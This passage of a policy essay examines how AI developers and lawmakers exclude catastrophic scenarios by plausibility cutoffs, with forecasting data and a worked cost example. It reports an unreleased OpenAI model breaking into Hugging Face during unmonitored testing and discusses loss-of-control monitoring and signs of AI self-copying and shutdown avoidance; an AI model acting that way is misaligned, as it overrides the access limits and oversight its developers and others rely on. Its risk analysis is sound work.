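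OpenAI also applies a less visible plausibility cutoff when it decides which models to monitor. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model. According to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. When a safeguard is certain to require that much extra computing, it is tempting to dismiss the scenario it guards against.

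After the breach, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. It was still applying the 2025 text when it classified Astra in September, and the safety posts it published between 7 October and 9 November 2026 do not include a new version.

Meta tries to avoid listing catastrophes for loss of control, one of its three areas. It considers many of the possible harms impossible to foresee, so it looks for failures that many pathways to harm would have to pass through. The two it tracks are losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in use. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of plausibility judgments, since a company can notice that its monitoring has failed without knowing what the model would have done next.

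Meta still has to judge that few pathways bypass both controls. It also assumes that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" if a system stopped performing as intended, which in effect gives the last step of the pathway a probability of one. That assumption may be prudent, but it is a much stronger claim about likelihood than anything in Meta's definition of "plausible".

### Foreseeable, material and probable

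The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) instead defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident of a certain size. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helped kill 200 people in one incident would therefore fall under OpenAI's legal framework but below the threshold of thousands of casualties in its Preparedness Framework.

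The law does not specify how likely a risk has to be before it is foreseeable and material. The words seem to require that a competent developer could see the danger coming and that it be large enough to matter, which combines likelihood with severity. A bill that New York was considering in 2025 used stricter language. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A disaster with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening could easily be foreseeable, but few people would call it probable.

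The legislature also excluded some risks by category. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists harm from publicly accessible information, harm from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion for federal activity presumably concerns who has authority over the federal government, since an accident in a government laboratory is as dangerous as one elsewhere.

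CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European code is voluntary but that companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks that signatories must always consider, and OpenAI's legal framework includes the same four. For each risk, a signatory develops scenarios and decides how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. This gives the company a lot of discretion, because the level of detail can determine which scenarios pass a probability threshold.

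The code sets a stricter standard for excluding risks. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) will often require signatories to use state-of-the-art methods unless they can show with a simpler method that the risk is "conclusively ruled out", so a company that wants to use a simpler method bears the burden of proof.

OpenAI says in its legal framework that it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It expresses the results as tiers that describe what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. An outsider can see the tier but not how likely OpenAI thinks an attack would be.

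### How far apart the forecasters are

If a company did publish a probability for an AI catastrophe, it would have to choose whose estimate to use. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held a tournament on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, and the others were mostly experts on particular threats. They spent months making forecasts, exchanging arguments and revising their answers.

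At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The tournament finished shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures show how the two groups disagreed then and are not current estimates.

With a 1% cutoff, a panel of superforecasters would have excluded extinction by AI, but a panel of AI experts would have included it. The result also depends on how the event is defined. Both panels would have kept another scenario from the tournament, in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimates of its probability were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for experts.

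In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that by 2025 an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

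One surprise does not prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. If the forecaster's probabilities are accurate, events given a 2.3% chance will happen about once in 43 cases. Across 40 independent questions of this kind, there would be a 61% chance of at least one surprise.

The institute made a more informative comparison between the forecasts and results on the olympiad and three other tests of AI ability. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress on all four tests. A single mistake about the general pace of AI would produce all four errors, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

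There is little evidence that the experts' 3% deserves more trust. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, and people's accuracy on those questions showed no clear relationship with how worried they were about extinction. A forecaster could be wrong about mathematics contests and right about whether AI will kill everyone. The institute now also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, at regular intervals. By 2026 it could follow how the same experts changed their minds, which should eventually show whose forecasts of AI progress are reliable but can't show who is right about extinction.

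### A catastrophe below the cutoff

To see how much can depend on such small probabilities, suppose a government has to choose between a strict and a light regime for AI. The strict regime costs 1 in every scenario, in a unit such as percent of national income. The light regime costs nothing unless a particular catastrophe occurs, in which case it costs 200. The strict regime would prevent that catastrophe.

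If the probability of catastrophe under the light regime is p, its expected cost is 200p. The two regimes break even when 200p = 1, which is when p = 0.5%.

Now suppose a panel estimates p at 0.6% and excludes any scenario with a probability below 1%, so it drops the catastrophe. In the only remaining scenario, the light regime has no regret and the strict regime has a regret of 1, so minimax regret selects the light regime. But at 0.6% the light regime has an expected cost of 1.2, which is higher than the strict regime's 1.

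| Probability of catastrophe | Expected cost, light | Expected cost, strict | Cheaper on average | Minimax regret, 1% cutoff | Minimax regret, no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 1 | Light | Light | Strict |
| 0.4% | 0.8 | 1 | Light | Light | Strict |
| 0.6% | 1.2 | 1 | Strict | Light | Strict |
| 3% | 6 | 1 | Strict | Strict | Strict |

Removing the cutoff would create the opposite error. With the catastrophe on the list, minimax regret selects the strict regime even if the catastrophe has a probability of 0.01%. At that probability, the strict regime costs 50 times as much on average as the light one. Judged by expected cost, the 1% cutoff gives the wrong answer for probabilities between 0.5% and 1%, and having no cutoff gives the wrong answer for all probabilities below 0.5%.

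The mistake at 0.6% adds only 0.2 to the expected cost, but it would be much larger if the catastrophe were worse. If the catastrophe cost 20,000 instead of 200, the break-even probability would be 0.005%, and a panel that excluded a probability just under 1% would accept an expected cost of almost 200 to save 1.

A panel could realistically arrive at an estimate near 0.6%. Suppose three superforecasters and one AI expert estimate the risk of extinction, and each gives their group's median from the 2022 tournament. If the panel combines the four figures with a geometric mean, which forecasters often use for probabilities, the result is 0.64%. An ordinary average gives 1.04%, just above the cutoff. The choice of averaging method, which most ministers would never hear about, could therefore decide whether extinction was on the list.

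The tournament figures can't simply replace p, though, because the government needs the probability of a catastrophe that strict rules would prevent. Like the asteroid in the flood example, extinction that happens whatever the government does doesn't affect the choice. With the experts' 3% and the costs in the example, the strict regime is cheaper on average only if it would prevent more than a sixth of the danger.

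Screening small risks one at a time can again hide a total above the cutoff. If a cyberattack, a biological weapon and a loss of control each had a 0.4% chance of causing the catastrophe, and no two could happen together, each would fall below a 1% cutoff although their total is 1.2%. Developers could make this mistake because they assess their risk categories separately. Assessing a risk over short periods can have the same effect. A risk of 0.6% per decade falls below a 1% cutoff every decade, but it adds up to about 3% over fifty years.

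### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing any policy on such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate one. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with car crashes, but no class of past events resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate the risk from theory. Astronomers can use physics to do this for asteroid strikes, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, and they see no reason why a government should defer to it.

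They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at forecasting very rare events. Forecasting contests commonly use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Saying 1% for dangers that really have one chance in 10,000 adds less than 0.0001 to the average score, so a forecaster could overstate every remote danger a hundredfold and still win.

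The example of the two regimes gives this objection some support. The government's choice depends on whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.4% or 0.6%. A statistician would need about 8,000 comparable cases to tell these apart with at most a 10% chance of error, and there are no comparable cases for AI catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company forced to stop developing a product could fairly ask for better grounds than the median of a survey.

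Forecasters and forecasting researchers have several answers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped run the 2022 tournament, had shown in earlier contests that some people give well-calibrated probabilities for one-off political events. This answers a general objection to subjective forecasts, but those contests covered events in the next few months or years, and few questions involved probabilities below 1%.

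Scott Alexander, an essayist who has organised public forecasting contests, had defended such probabilities a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that a number expresses an opinion more clearly than the vague words people would otherwise use. An official who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" could mean 30% or one in a million, and those call for very different policies. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the opinion is well founded.

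In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out what would change people's minds, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was still about 0.12%. But the participants identified some developments before 2030 that would narrow the gap. One of the most important was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A government could use a list of such developments even if it distrusted both probabilities.

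### Whether the critics need likelihood judgments too

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put more emphasis on resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong.

Suppose the example had a third option, in which the government requires companies to report incidents and strengthens the defences of hospitals and power stations. This costs 0.1 in every scenario and halves the damage from the catastrophe to 100. Its expected cost is 0.1 + 100p, which is lower than either of the other regimes' for any probability between 0.1% and 0.9%. People who disagree about whether p is 0.4% or 0.6% can now agree on what to do.

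Minimax regret would never select resilience here. If the catastrophe is on the list, resilience has a regret of 99.1 and the rule selects the strict regime. If the catastrophe is off the list, the rule selects the light regime because it costs nothing. So in this case Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is better than minimax regret, even though minimax regret was meant to suit people without probabilities.

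Their advice still depends on judgments about likelihood, because someone has to choose the top and bottom of the range of estimates. A range from 0.1% to 0.9% supports resilience, but one that extends to the experts' 3% does not, because at that probability resilience has an expected cost of 3.1 and the strict regime costs 1. The requirement that a policy do good even if the risk is negligible also rules out the strict regime whatever the probability of the catastrophe, so a government that applies it is accepting that the probability is not high enough to justify the cost.

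Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their view of AI as a normal technology is partly a prediction. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. If they thought a sudden jump in capability was about as likely as slow progress, they would have less reason to favour measures that take years to build.

This does not make their position inconsistent, because they object to precise probabilities of extinction, and their own judgments are much coarser. A person can think that slow progress is more likely than a sudden jump without knowing whether the probability of a catastrophe is 0.4% or 0.6%. But a critic who thinks they have left out the most dangerous scenarios can fairly ask how unlikely they consider those scenarios, and they could not reply that they make no such judgments.

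### What an analyst should disclose

The analyst should first say who did the screening. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat models, with outside advice where the company thinks it appropriate. At Meta, experts attend workshops to identify new dangers, and a Chief AI Officer oversees the process. Both companies describe the roles involved, but a reader also needs to know what kinds of expert took part, since superforecasters and AI experts would have set different cutoffs.

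It can even be unclear whether an office that assesses risks still exists. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The analyst should also state which test each excluded scenario failed. "Not plausible" is too vague, because it can mean that a scenario has no known pathway, that nobody can simulate it, or that it is improbable. If the reason was low probability, the analyst should give the threshold, the period it covers and how the panel combined its members' estimates. Some details may have to stay private for security. Meta withholds the individual steps of its threat scenarios, which is reasonable for a biological weapon, but a company can publish its reason for excluding a scenario without revealing those steps.

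It is most useful to disclose which excluded scenarios could change the decision. None of OpenAI's five criteria or Meta's four requires this, though it takes only a little arithmetic once the analyst has listed the options and their costs. The analyst puts each excluded scenario back and works out its break-even probability, as the port of Los Angeles did for extreme sea-level rise. If that probability is higher than the cutoff, leaving the scenario out was harmless. If it is lower, as in the example (0.5% against a 1% cutoff), the panel may have excluded a scenario that should have determined the decision. The analyst should then repeat the check for groups of excluded scenarios, because several small dangers may together change the decision.

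This is harder for a developer than for a government with two regimes to compare, because there are no agreed cost estimates for most AI catastrophes. A developer could still publish a rough version, listing the dangers it left out for reasons other than low probability and the additional safeguards that including them would have required.

Finally, the analyst should say when the panel will review the list again. A judgment that a scenario is implausible can become outdated, as climate scientists found with their highest emission pathway, and AI changes faster than energy systems do. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant. Under its legal framework, it must also complete an assessment every 12 months and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Meta promises a review at least once a year.

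Reassessing only on a fixed schedule is too slow. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and confirmed that it was 25 days later. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for these frameworks with a section on events that should trigger a reassessment. For the panel in the example, a suitable trigger might be an independent finding that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which both sides of the forecasting dispute said would affect their views. The panel should name the trigger before anyone knows whether it will happen, and say who is responsible for noticing it.
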